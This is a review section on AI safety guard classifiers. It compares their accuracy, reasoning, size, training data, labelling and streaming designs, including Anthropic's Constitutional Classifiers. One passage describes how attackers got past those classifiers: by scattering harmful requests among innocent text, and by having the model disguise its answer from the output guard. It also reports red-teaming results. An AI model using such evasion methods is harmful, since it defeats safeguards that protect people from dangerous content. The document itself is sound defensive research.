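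#### How accurate?

GLiGuard's average response F1 was 82.7%, slightly above WildGuard and 1.4 points below Qwen3Guard-8B. This comparison makes GLiGuard look impressive for such a small model, but it depends heavily on one test set, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5% and the other guards scored between 42.5% and 70.5%. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports much higher scores for two of those guards on a set with the same name, with WildGuard at 92.6% and Qwen3Guard-8B at 90.9%.

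The other guards' SafeRLHF scores in the GLiGuard comparison are also identical to those Wang and Li published the year before. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore probably took these scores from earlier work, and may have tested GLiGuard on a different selection of examples. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1%, WildGuard 88.5% and Qwen3Guard-8B 88.6%. GLiGuard scored lowest on XSTest, at 74.3%. XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the team found that surface cues there sometimes triggered GLiGuard's harm labels.

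The team's examples of errors all come from prompts, and they support the same conclusion. GLiGuard flagged a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

Opir is a family of encoder guards that also appeared in May 2026. The larger versions can label kinds of harm, with the possible labels in the input as in GLiGuard. The two "edge" versions have under 100 million parameters and only answer safe or unsafe. Stepanov and Smechov's tests are useful because they measured both speed and accuracy for several designs. The table shows the time for one text of 1,024 tokens and the average score on the four response sets. (Their F1 is the mean of two scores, one with harmful as the positive class and one with safe, so it is not comparable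 with the F1 scores elsewhere in this section.)

| Guard | Design | Time | Average score on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Writes a label | 309 ms | 86.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Writes a label | 98 ms | 86.3% |
| WildGuard | Writes a label | 243 ms | 85.4% |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 26 ms | 84.1% |
| Opir-edge-multilang | Encoder | 16 ms | 82.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Writes a label | 91 ms | 76.2% |
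| Opir-edge | Encoder | 9 ms | 75.7% |
| GLiGuard | Encoder | 29 ms | 69.0% |

The best encoder came within 2.5 points of the best decoder and took less than a tenth of the time. Opir-edge did badly mostly because it is trained for English and one of the four sets is multilingual. It averaged 82.6% on the other three.

The ranking may be unreliable for two reasons. First, Opir's training data includes parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard training sets, and two of the four tests come from the same collections. Second, Qwen3Guard scored surprisingly low, given that it beat WildGuard in the three other comparisons mentioned so far. The set-up may have put it at a disadvantage, and possibly GLiGuard too.

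### Does it help to reason first?

A reasoning guard writes an analysis before giving its verdict. GuardReasoner, for example, reasons step by step about whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful, then answers all three questions. Liu and colleagues first trained it on examples of reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then selected cases that the guard got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and trained it to prefer the reasoning that led to the right answer.

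YuFeng-XGuard normally does the opposite and explains afterwards, so its explanation can't improve the verdict. Its developers did try the other order, though. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran another controlled comparison at NVIDIA, using the same base model and the same training examples with and without reasoning. All three teams report F1 on responses:

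| Experiment | Verdict only or first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Sreedhar and colleagues, 8B | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, ordinary training | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, with reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 80.9% |

Reasoning adds about a point at best, and it can make a guard worse. Even GuardReasoner's gain came mostly from extra training on difficult cases, and reasoning alone raised its F1 by only 0.3 points. In the NVIDIA experiment, scores typically varied by up to half a point between runs, which is as large as the gain.

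Reasoning before giving a verdict lowered YuFeng-XGuard's score on responses until the developers added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They decided that the benefit did not justify the delay and left this stage out of the released guard.

Claims of much larger gains from reasoning usually rest on comparisons with weaker guards. Liu and colleagues say that GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by an average of 20.8 points, but that average includes refusal detection, which Llama Guard 3 wasn't built for. On the five response sets that Sai and colleagues used, GuardReasoner was only 2.1 points ahead of WildGuard, which doesn't reason.

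#### Unusual policies

The case for reasoning is better when the policy differs from the one in training. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised the average F1 on two tests of custom policies from 84.5% to 87.8%. F1 rose from 81.8% to 88.2% on CoSA, which tests settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions for a film. It rose by only half a point on the other test, which includes prompts about financial and tax advice, among other topics.

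A guard that has learned to flag slurs has to detect that the policy allows them here, and writing out the rule may help it do so.

#### What reasoning costs

Estimates of the delay can differ more than a hundredfold for the same guard. Liu and colleagues report 36 ms per query for GuardReasoner-8B, compared with 14 ms for a version without reasoning. Sai and colleagues report 4,408 ms for GuardReasoner-8B and 111 ms for Llama Guard 3. Each team used one Nvidia H100 chip, and GuardReasoner-8B wrote 260 to 290 tokens per query in both tests.

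The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues processed many queries at once and divided the total time by the number of queries, while Sai and colleagues apparently ran them one by one. If so, 36 ms is a fair guide to the computing power each query uses, but a user would wait closer to four seconds for a verdict.

Other tests found smaller delays. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces ARBITER, which generates an argument that a text is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard without reasoning.

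#### Keeping the benefit without the wait

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to shorten the reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues cut it from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15. The extra delay fell from 171% to 35%, and F1 on responses was 83.9%, no worse than with full reasoning. But on custom policies, most of the gain disappeared.

They also trained a guard on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. When classifying responses, it scored 84.4% with reasoning off and 84.2% with it on. This suggests that a guard can learn from examples of reasoning without having to generate any itself, at least under a familiar policy.

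A third approach has the model reason without writing out its steps. CoLaGuard, by Sai and colleagues, starts as an ordinary reasoning guard. During training, the researchers gradually replace the written steps with "latent" steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The finished guard takes six latent steps before giving its verdict. Its average F1 on responses was 83.3%, about the same as GuardReasoner's 83.1%, and it took 342 ms instead of 4,408 ms. That is still three times as long as Llama Guard 3 takes.

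People can't read latent reasoning, so these guards' decisions come without an explanation, and Sai and colleagues warn that biases from the training data may be harder to spot. LR-Guard, introduced in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, can reconstruct its reasoning in words on request. Even when it did this, it ran 3.5 times as fast as ARBITER, the guard it learned from.

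### Are larger guards better?

Larger guards usually score higher, but not by much. The fairest test compares different sizes of the same guard, which share a policy and most of their training data. The table gives average F1 on responses. The test sets differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Guard | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 81.3% (0.6B) | 83.4% (4B) | 83.6% (8B) |
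| GuardReasoner | 80.8% (1B) | 82.5% (3B) | 83.1% (8B) |
| CoLaGuard | 82.6% (3B) | – | 83.3% (8B) |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84.8% (0.6B) | – | 85.7% (8B) |

Going from about 1 billion parameters to 3 or 4 billion adds around two points, and going to 8 billion adds less than one more. ShieldGemma is an exception, with larger gains from size. Its 2B version averaged 33.8% on the sets that Sai and colleagues used, and its 9B version averaged 57.6%. On the four sets that Wang and Li report, the 9B version had 56.8% and the 27B version 61.9%.

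Average scores on standard tests may understate the disadvantages of a small guard model. On responses to jailbreak attacks, YuFeng-XGuard's 0.6B version scored 79.6% and the 8B version 82.3%. The gap on multilingual responses was also about three points. Only the 8B version can follow a policy supplied at the time of use.

Across model families, size does not reliably predict performance. On the seven response sets in *YuFeng-XGuard*, Llama Guard 4 (12B) averaged 67.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B averaged 81.8%, while Qwen3Guard-0.6B reached 81.3% in strict mode. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude from similar results that data, training and specialisation matter more than scale. They are probably right, but a guard can also score well because its policy happens to match the test.

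YuFeng-XGuard's 0.6B version beat Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode by an average of 1.2 points across the seven sets. That lead depends on S-Eval, the set that also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's taxonomy and some of its training data. Without S-Eval, the 0.6B guard averages 84.0% and Qwen3Guard-8B averages 84.4%.

### What each design suits

A score-reading guard of 3 or 4 billion parameters seems a sensible default for a chatbot that holds back its answer until the guard has checked it. It has a short delay and an adjustable threshold, and a larger model would add little accuracy.

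An encoder makes more sense if the company has to check a huge number of short texts or lacks a powerful chip. Opir-edge might suit an English-language app that needs a plain safe-or-unsafe answer in about 10 ms. The company should first try it on harmless responses from its own product, since words like "charge" or "punish" may lead it to flag safe text as unsafe.

Guards that write several labels are useful when nobody is waiting for the response, because a quarter of a second per response hardly matters then. For example, a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may want to know how often each one refuses and how often it causes harm, and WildGuard labels both in one call.

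Full reasoning is worth the extra computation when the policy is unusual or a person will review the decision. A film studio whose policy allows graphic violence could use it, as could a moderation team handling appeals. If a team only wants explanations for responses the guard has flagged, YuFeng-XGuard's order, with the verdict before the explanation, takes less computation because the guard can stop after the verdict for all other responses.

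These guards normally judge a finished response. An application that shows text as the model writes it would have to run them repeatedly on the growing response, so some developers instead attach a small classifier that scores each token.

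## Where do the training examples and their labels come from?

A guard's training examples seem to matter more than its base model. Rao and colleagues tried several base models for WildGuard and saw only small differences, which they took as a sign of the training data's importance. Each example is a prompt, or a prompt with a response, labeled as harmful or not. Guards learn from at least tens of thousands of examples, and some from more than a million. In most recent datasets, language models wrote most of the text and chose the labels.

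### Who writes the harmful responses?

Harmful prompts are easy to write, but harmful responses are scarce because chatbots trained to be safe refuse most harmful requests. Developers therefore generate the responses with models that refuse less often.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took provocative questions that people had written to test an AI assistant and had Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with little safety training, answer each one several times. In the first release of their dataset, 57% of the answers were unsafe. The Qwen team instead used a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Rao and colleagues sent their prompts to eight models with an added instruction to comply or to refuse. Three of the eight were Dolphin models, uncensored variants of open models.

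Ordinary models may refuse to write harmful prompts, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (*CHILLGuard*, 2026) had to use a Dolphin model to write some of the prompts for their Chinese guard.

Unsafe responses remain a minority even with these methods. Lenin and colleagues included models with reduced safety tuning when they generated the first 478,532 responses for HaloGuard 2.0. More than half of the responses came from the harmful part of the policy, but only 30.2% were unsafe, because the models often refused harmful prompts or answered them safely.

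The other source is real conversations, such as those in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chats between people and language models. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, found that the two most common categories were non-violent crimes and hate in WildGuardMix, a largely synthetic dataset, but sex crimes and sexual content in the real chats. If a guard is trained only on invented examples, its training data could therefore include too little of what users actually ask for.

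### Four public datasets

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99,734 question-and-answer pairs | Over 70 crowdworkers | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial |
| WildGuardMix, training part | 86,759 items, of which 37,976 have a response | Mostly GPT-4, with a human check of 500 items | Terms of agreement |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 samples | Human annotators and a "jury" of language models | Designed for commercial use |
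| PolyGuardMix | 1.91 million items in 17 languages, of which 1.08 million have a response | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | ODC-BY, promised on publication |

BeaverTails has the most human labels on responses, but its licence rules out commercial use. *Aegis2.0* cites the lack of human-labelled data that companies can use as a reason for building NVIDIA's dataset, for which a jury of models helped judge whether responses were safe.

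#### BeaverTails

The size usually given for BeaverTails is 333,963 pairs, but this counts labels. Each distinct pair received 3.34 labels on average, from different crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers judged each question and answer together, and marked a pair safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 categories. A harmful question can therefore be part of a safe pair. For example, Alpaca answered "How do we get rid of homeless people?" with suggestions such as affordable housing and mental health care.

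Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. The responses also lack variety, since Alpaca generated all 30,207 in the first release. They average 61 words, while current chatbots often write much longer answers.

#### WildGuardMix

GPT-4 labelled the eight models' responses, and Rao and colleagues reclassified those that had not come out as intended (for example, a refusal from a model told to comply). Most of the mistakes made by an early version of the guard involved responses that complied but added warnings or caveats, so the team had GPT-4 write 2,334 more responses of the kinds the guard had confused.

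Over half of the training items are prompts with no response, but they still seem to help an output guard. When the researchers left out prompts taken from older, human-written datasets, none of which included a response, average F1 on public response tests fell from 82.4% to 76.4%. Training a guard only on response harm, without the other two tasks, also gave 76.4%. On WildGuard's own test, however, each change lowered F1 by less than a point. Perhaps the guard partly uses the prompt's harmfulness to judge the response, which would help more on some tests than on others.

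#### PolyGuardMix

PolyGuardMix is less varied than its size suggests, because about 1.47 million of its items are machine translations of WildGuardMix. That is almost exactly the total for 86,759 items in each of 17 languages. The other 0.43 million come from real chats.

Kumar and colleagues relabelled the English items with Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o. Where their labels differed, the team decided using WildGuardMix's original labels and the judgement of Llama 3.1 405B. They then copied each English label to all the translations. For the real chats they used GPT-4o alone, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly in languages other than English.

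Copying labels assumes that translation doesn't change whether a text is harmful. To check this, the researchers had three people label 50 items in each of the 16 other languages, in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions had an agreement score of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same people judged both versions, which probably raised the score, but the score is still good evidence that the translations kept the meaning.

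### How often do the labellers agree?

The three people agreed with one another much less, at 0.46 on the same scale. Judging whether a text was harmful therefore caused far more disagreement than how it had been translated.

Other datasets show a similar problem, and it is worst for response harm. The annotators of WildGuard's test set had agreement scores of 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal, 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. GPT-4's labels for the training data matched the majority of human annotators on 95% of items for refusals, 92% for prompt harm and 82% for response harm.

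BeaverTails' crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. About 51% agreement would be expected by chance, because the question-answer pairs are split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. If 81.68% is the share of annotator pairs who agreed, it corresponds to a chance-corrected score of about 0.63, which is the number to compare with 0.50.

An output guard therefore learns from the least certain of the three kinds of label. GPT-4 differed from the human majority on 18% of response labels, though not all of these are mistakes, since people would dispute many of them too. A guard can't learn a clear boundary from this data because the labellers didn't agree on one.

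Disagreement also seems concentrated in the responses that matter most. Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers, GPT-4 and their own guard judge four chatbots' answers to 140 harmful prompts. The three judges disagreed more about the two Alpaca models, which gave more unsafe answers, than about the other two chatbots.

### How the Qwen team made 1.19 million examples

Qwen3Guard's training data shows how far developers can automate the work. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it has over 1.19 million examples, of which 58.8% are responses. The team built it in six main steps:

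1. **Write prompts.** The team divided its policy into narrow topics, collected a few prompts for each and had language models write more. It also gave the models keywords to include. For explosives these were words like "bomb", "TNT" and "black powder".
2. **Add safe partners.** Some unsafe prompts got a safe partner with the same structure, such as "How to make a cake" for "How to make a bomb".
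3. **Collect responses.** People and ordinary chatbots supplied some. Qwen2.5-72B-Base, the base model, supplied harmful ones, and reasoning models supplied examples of the "thinking" they write before an answer.
4. **Label by vote.** Several Qwen models labelled the examples, and the team combined their votes.
5. **Translate.** A Qwen translation model put the examples into 15 more languages. The team checked the results automatically and reviewed a random sample by hand.
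6. **Relabel.** After creating the "controversial" label, the team split the data in half again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels on the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

The voted labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. That is good, but a dataset this large could still contain many errors. An F1 of 0.9 could mean that one in ten "unsafe" labels is wrong and that the vote missed one in ten unsafe examples. The team also used a small set of human labels as a reference when combining the votes. If it used the same set to measure F1, the reported score is probably a little too high.

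Relabelling had a small effect. It raised the 4B guard's average F1 on responses by 0.50 points in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode, and on prompts by 0.47 and 1.10. Scores in NVIDIA's reasoning experiment varied by about half a point between runs, so the smaller gains could be partly chance. The largest gain was on ToxicChat prompts, at 3.3 points in strict mode and 1.9 in loose mode. Among the response tests, only the one made of reasoning text improved by more than a point in both modes.

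The cake and bomb example trains the guard not to treat "make" as a sign of harm, but the guard can still distinguish the two prompts by the word "bomb". If most training prompts that mention bombs are harmful, the guard may flag a history student's question about the Blitz.

### Writing the policy first

The approach in *HaloGuard 1.0* is meant to prevent this. HaloGuard 1.0 is an input guard, so its training data consists only of prompts. Its developers at Astroware AI generated the data from a detailed written policy, which they call a constitution. The idea comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public.

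The constitution has 46 policies. Of these, 29 describe a kind of harm, such as offensive cyber activity or fraud, and 17 describe harmless subjects, such as programming or education. The developers split the policies into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and generated examples for each subcategory. This lets them notice gaps in coverage and reduces repetition, since a general instruction to write prompts about violence would tend to produce the same few obvious ideas.

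Each harmful subcategory comes with a list of words that also appear in legitimate text and a list of the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with the harm. For arson, the words include "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire science education.

The developers use these lists to generate pairs of prompts that share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but one has a harmful purpose and the other a legitimate one. The legitimate prompt takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. To make the prompts less artificial, the generator imitates the length and tone of real ones. When the developers disguise a harmful prompt as role-play or put it inside a block of code, they do the same to harmless prompts so that the disguise doesn't indicate harm.

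The finished corpus has 1,259,451 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful subcategory | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 17.2% |

### What near-boundary examples teach

Nearly half of the corpus is therefore harmless text that looks a bit like harmful text. Suppose a guard's training data has 100 prompts containing "accelerant", all of them harmful. The guard can classify all 100 correctly just by flagging the word. Adding a million cake recipes wouldn't change this, because recipes don't mention accelerants. But if we add 100 harmless prompts about fire investigation that also contain the word, flagging it is right only half the time, and the guard must learn other differences between the two groups to classify them correctly.

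Training data for guards contains a far higher proportion of harmful text than real traffic does, so a guard may flag anything unusual, such as an angry tone or odd formatting. Ordinary safe text, such as everyday prompts about homework and cooking, corrects for this. The developers distinguish "boundary" false positives, like the fire investigator's question, from "baseline" false positives on ordinary requests, and use separate data to reduce each.

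For responses, the boundary is often a matter of detail. A general account of how a poison affects the body may be acceptable when a recipe for it is not. Lenin and colleagues therefore wrote harmless responses on sensitive topics at several levels of detail, so that HaloGuard 2.0 could learn how much each policy allows. (Shieldstral's contrastive pairs work differently, by keeping the text the same and changing the question.)

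The harmful half of each pair is just as important. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had started to classify whole topics as safe.

This is the best evidence that the pairing matters. HaloGuard 1.0 scored well on prompts, with an average F1 of 90.9% for the 0.8B version, but this doesn't show how much the near-boundary examples contributed, because the guard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its policy and the rest of its data.

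### What a guard inherits from its labellers

A guard can be slightly better than the model that labelled its data. If the labeller's mistakes are random, they pull the guard in different directions and partly cancel out. WildGuard, which learned mostly from GPT-4's labels, averaged 82.4% on public response tests, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4 itself. (On WildGuard's own test set, GPT-4 was ahead by 77.3% to 75.4%.)

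A labeller's consistent mistakes don't cancel out. If the labeller always marks frank medical advice as harmful, the classifier learns to do the same, and more data from that labeller only reinforces the mistake.

The labels in PolyGuardMix may have led a guard trained on it to flag too much. Llama 3.1 405B tended to call disputed items harmful, so the final labels mark more items as harmful than either Llama Guard 3 or GPT-4o did. PolyGuard-Qwen, which was trained on this data, later scored 63.4% on XSTest responses in the Qwen team's comparison, while WildGuard scored 94.7%. XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a guard that flags too much scores badly on it. The two guards were trained on many of the same English examples, but they have different base models, and PolyGuard was also trained on real chats that were not in WildGuard's training data. The labels are therefore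 a plausible but unproven cause of the gap.

A majority vote among labellers improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Three labellers who are each right 90% of the time would reach a correct majority 97% of the time if their errors were independent. Models from one family probably share many errors, and Qwen3Guard is an extreme case of relying on one family. Qwen models wrote harmful responses, labelled them, translated them and corrected the labels, and the guard itself is a retrained Qwen model.

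Yu and colleagues labelled their examples with four models from different developers and used a fifth to break ties. This should catch more individual errors, but all five models came from Chinese organisations. The researchers chose them for a policy whose first heading is "Violations of Core Socialist Values", and a company that downloads the guard also gets that judgement of what is harmful. Guards with American labellers also come with a judgement of what is harmful, though an American company may be less likely to notice it.

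Training examples and labels can also come from earlier datasets. CHILLGuard's training data includes Chinese examples from PolyGuard. Those come largely from WildGuardMix, which includes prompts from older Anthropic datasets. Yu and colleagues relabelled the examples they took, so they didn't simply copy old mistakes. But a kind of harm that is missing from WildGuardMix may still be missing from later datasets built on it.

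Using models to check training data can make the data worse. HaloGuard 1.0 used a model to check whether 30 harmful prompts kept their meaning when translated into Amharic. The model rejected 29, but the developers reviewed the translations and found them accurate. They turned off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so these languages, which have the least safety data, also get less checking than the others.

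### Learning the wrong difference

A guard learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the safe ones, even if it has nothing to do with harm. For example, all the translated prompts used to train an early version of HaloGuard 1.0 were harmful. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

The developers then translated harmless prompts too, which helped but did not solve the problem. In their multilingual evaluation, the 0.8B guard still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in the European group. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 26.7% of the European data. This contradicts the developers' statement that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest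 shares of harmful training examples. The cause is probably something else, such as translation quality or how well the base model knows these languages.

Writing style can mislead an output guard in the same way. If uncensored models write most of the harmful responses and ordinary chatbots write most of the safe ones, the guard can do well in training by recognising which kind of model wrote each response. It would then do worse on a harmful answer from a polished commercial chatbot, which its users need it to catch. Qwen3Guard's data could have this problem, since the team used a base model specifically for harmful responses. Alpaca's answers in BeaverTails carry less of this risk because the same model wrote both the safe and the unsafe ones, but a guard trained only on them might not work well on other models' answers.

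Lenin and colleagues seem to have had this problem with HaloGuard 2.0. They tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and counted a pair as correct only if the guard flagged just the harmful one. After they trained the guard on new pairs in which a different model wrote each response, its accuracy rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers think the guard had partly learned to tell the two models apart, and from then on they had the same model write both responses in a pair.

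## How can a harmful response be stopped while it is being written?

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, but most guards need the finished response. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), an application using such a guard must either hold the response back until the guard has checked it or show the text at once and risk the user reading something harmful before the check is done.

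Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and its answer is 600 tokens long. If the application withholds the answer until the guard has checked all of it, the user waits 12 seconds, plus the time the guard takes. If the application shows the text as it is written, a harmful answer may be complete before anything stops it.

One compromise is to run an ordinary guard again every few words, but each run rereads everything written so far. Checking a 640-token response every 32 tokens takes 20 runs, and the guard reads 6,720 tokens in total. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on responses that grew one sentence at a time, and counted a safe response as a false positive if the guard flagged it at any point. On the paper's own test set, the ordinary Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 45.4% of safe responses, while the streaming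 version of the same guard flagged 12.6%.

A streaming guard scores each token as it arrives. It keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so each new token takes only one short step. But it has to decide without seeing the rest of the response. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. *FreoStream* (2026) tries to address this limitation.

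A streaming guard, which checks a response as it is being written, can stop a response that would have stayed safe or stop a harmful one too late. F1 doesn't measure this delay, because a harmful response counts as caught even if the guard flags it at the last word.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described two guards for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, one that checked prompts and one that scored responses token by token. They were meant specifically to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, especially through "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

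The training data came from a constitution that listed harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the example for chemical weapons, buying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A model without safety training wrote prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The researchers expanded this data by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms. To cover a new threat, they could edit the constitution and generate new data.

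The output guard learned from labels for whole responses. At every token, it learned to predict whether the full response would be harmful, so nobody had to mark where the harm began. The disadvantage is that training also treats the innocent opening words of a harmful response as harmful, although many safe responses open with the same words.

#### What it cost

The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product unusable. But participants in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none of their reports contained a universal jailbreak.

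Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needs less compute and covers only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

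The researchers also measured what each guard contributed, using a sample of the attacks on the prototype. With Claude's safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input guard reduced this to 2%. Adding the output guard stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks, which brought the success rate down to 0.5%.

#### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers later found ways around the pair of guards. Some scattered a harmful request among innocent-looking pieces of text. Others had the model disguise its answer, which worked because the output guard checked the response without the prompt that explained the disguise. The researchers replaced the two guards with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with its prompt. It was harder to get around but took 50% more computing power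 than the pair.

A two-stage design is meant to reduce the compute needed. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a guard that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than directly to a refusal.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations, numbers that the model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's chatbot through an online service can't add one.

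The researchers trained the probe with two adjustments. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not stop a response. They also weighted the training error at each token by the exponential of the averaged score:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the averaged raw score at token t, and the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. If the probe scores the opening of a response at −4 and a later passage at +2, a token in the later passage counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening (e⁶ ≈ 403). The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty, even if the whole response is labeled harmful. This largely removes the disadvantage of the 2025 training method. In a harmless response, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring token, which makes sense because a single flag is enough to stop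 the response.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined its own score with the probe's. The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard and output guard | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
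| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older guards used, not of the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That is correct relative to the 0.38% published in 2025, but the older pair in this table refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The clearest gain from the probe is therefore that it uses less compute. Too few weaknesses were found to rank the last three systems by robustness, since one more would have doubled the final system's rate.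 The improvement in robustness over the older pair is better supported, because all three newer systems show it.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Anthropic's classifiers are closed, so other developers need an open streaming guard. The Qwen team released one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, with its ordinary guard and in the same three sizes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it has two small classifiers, called heads, attached to the last layer of a language model. One head classifies the prompt once it is complete, and the other classifies the response at every token. Each head assigns a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm.

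#### Finding the first unsafe token

To train the response head, the team needed to know where each unsafe response became unsafe. This point is the onset. People often disagree about the exact token, so the team located it automatically:

1. It cut each unsafe response after every token.
2. Several language models continued the text from each cut.
3. The ordinary Qwen3Guard labelled the completed responses. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate.
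4. A large model, Qwen3-235B, read only the text before the cut and decided whether it was already unsafe.
5. The first token to pass both checks became the onset. That token and all later ones received the response's label, and the earlier ones counted as safe.

The fourth step is necessary because a language model may write a harmful continuation of innocent words. If nine out of ten continuations of "Sure, first you" were harmful, the third step would mark those words as unsafe, but a judge that sees only those words should not.

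In use, the guard flags a response only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so a single stray score doesn't stop the response.

#### What streaming costs in accuracy

The table gives average F1 on seven sets of English responses, using whichever of the strict and loose modes did better on each set.

| Size | Ordinary Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
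| 0.6B | 82.0% | 79.2% | −2.8 |
| 4B | 83.7% | 81.8% | −1.9 |
| 8B | 83.9% | 81.1% | −2.8 |

Losing two or three points seems acceptable if the guard can judge a response while it is being written. The loss is about as large as the gain a developer would get by moving from the smallest ordinary guard to the largest.

#### Does it stop in time?

The Qwen team had annotators mark the first harmful sentence in 813 unsafe responses. The guard first flagged the response within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Timing was worse when the text also included the "thinking" that reasoning models write before an answer. In those texts, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

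Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses and counted a flag as on time if it came at or before the end of the marked sentence. The 8B guard in strict mode flagged 89.9% of the responses on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%.

These results can't show whether a guard is able to wait through a safe opening and stop when the harm begins. Every response in the set is unsafe, and the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. A guard that flagged everything at the first word would therefore always be on time.

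Kavumba and colleagues doubt that a guard needs the exact point where harm begins. Their guard, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. To create the training targets, they had four models each write four continuations from a given point, then averaged the harm scores of all 16. If 12 were clearly harmful and 4 clearly safe, the target would be 0.75.

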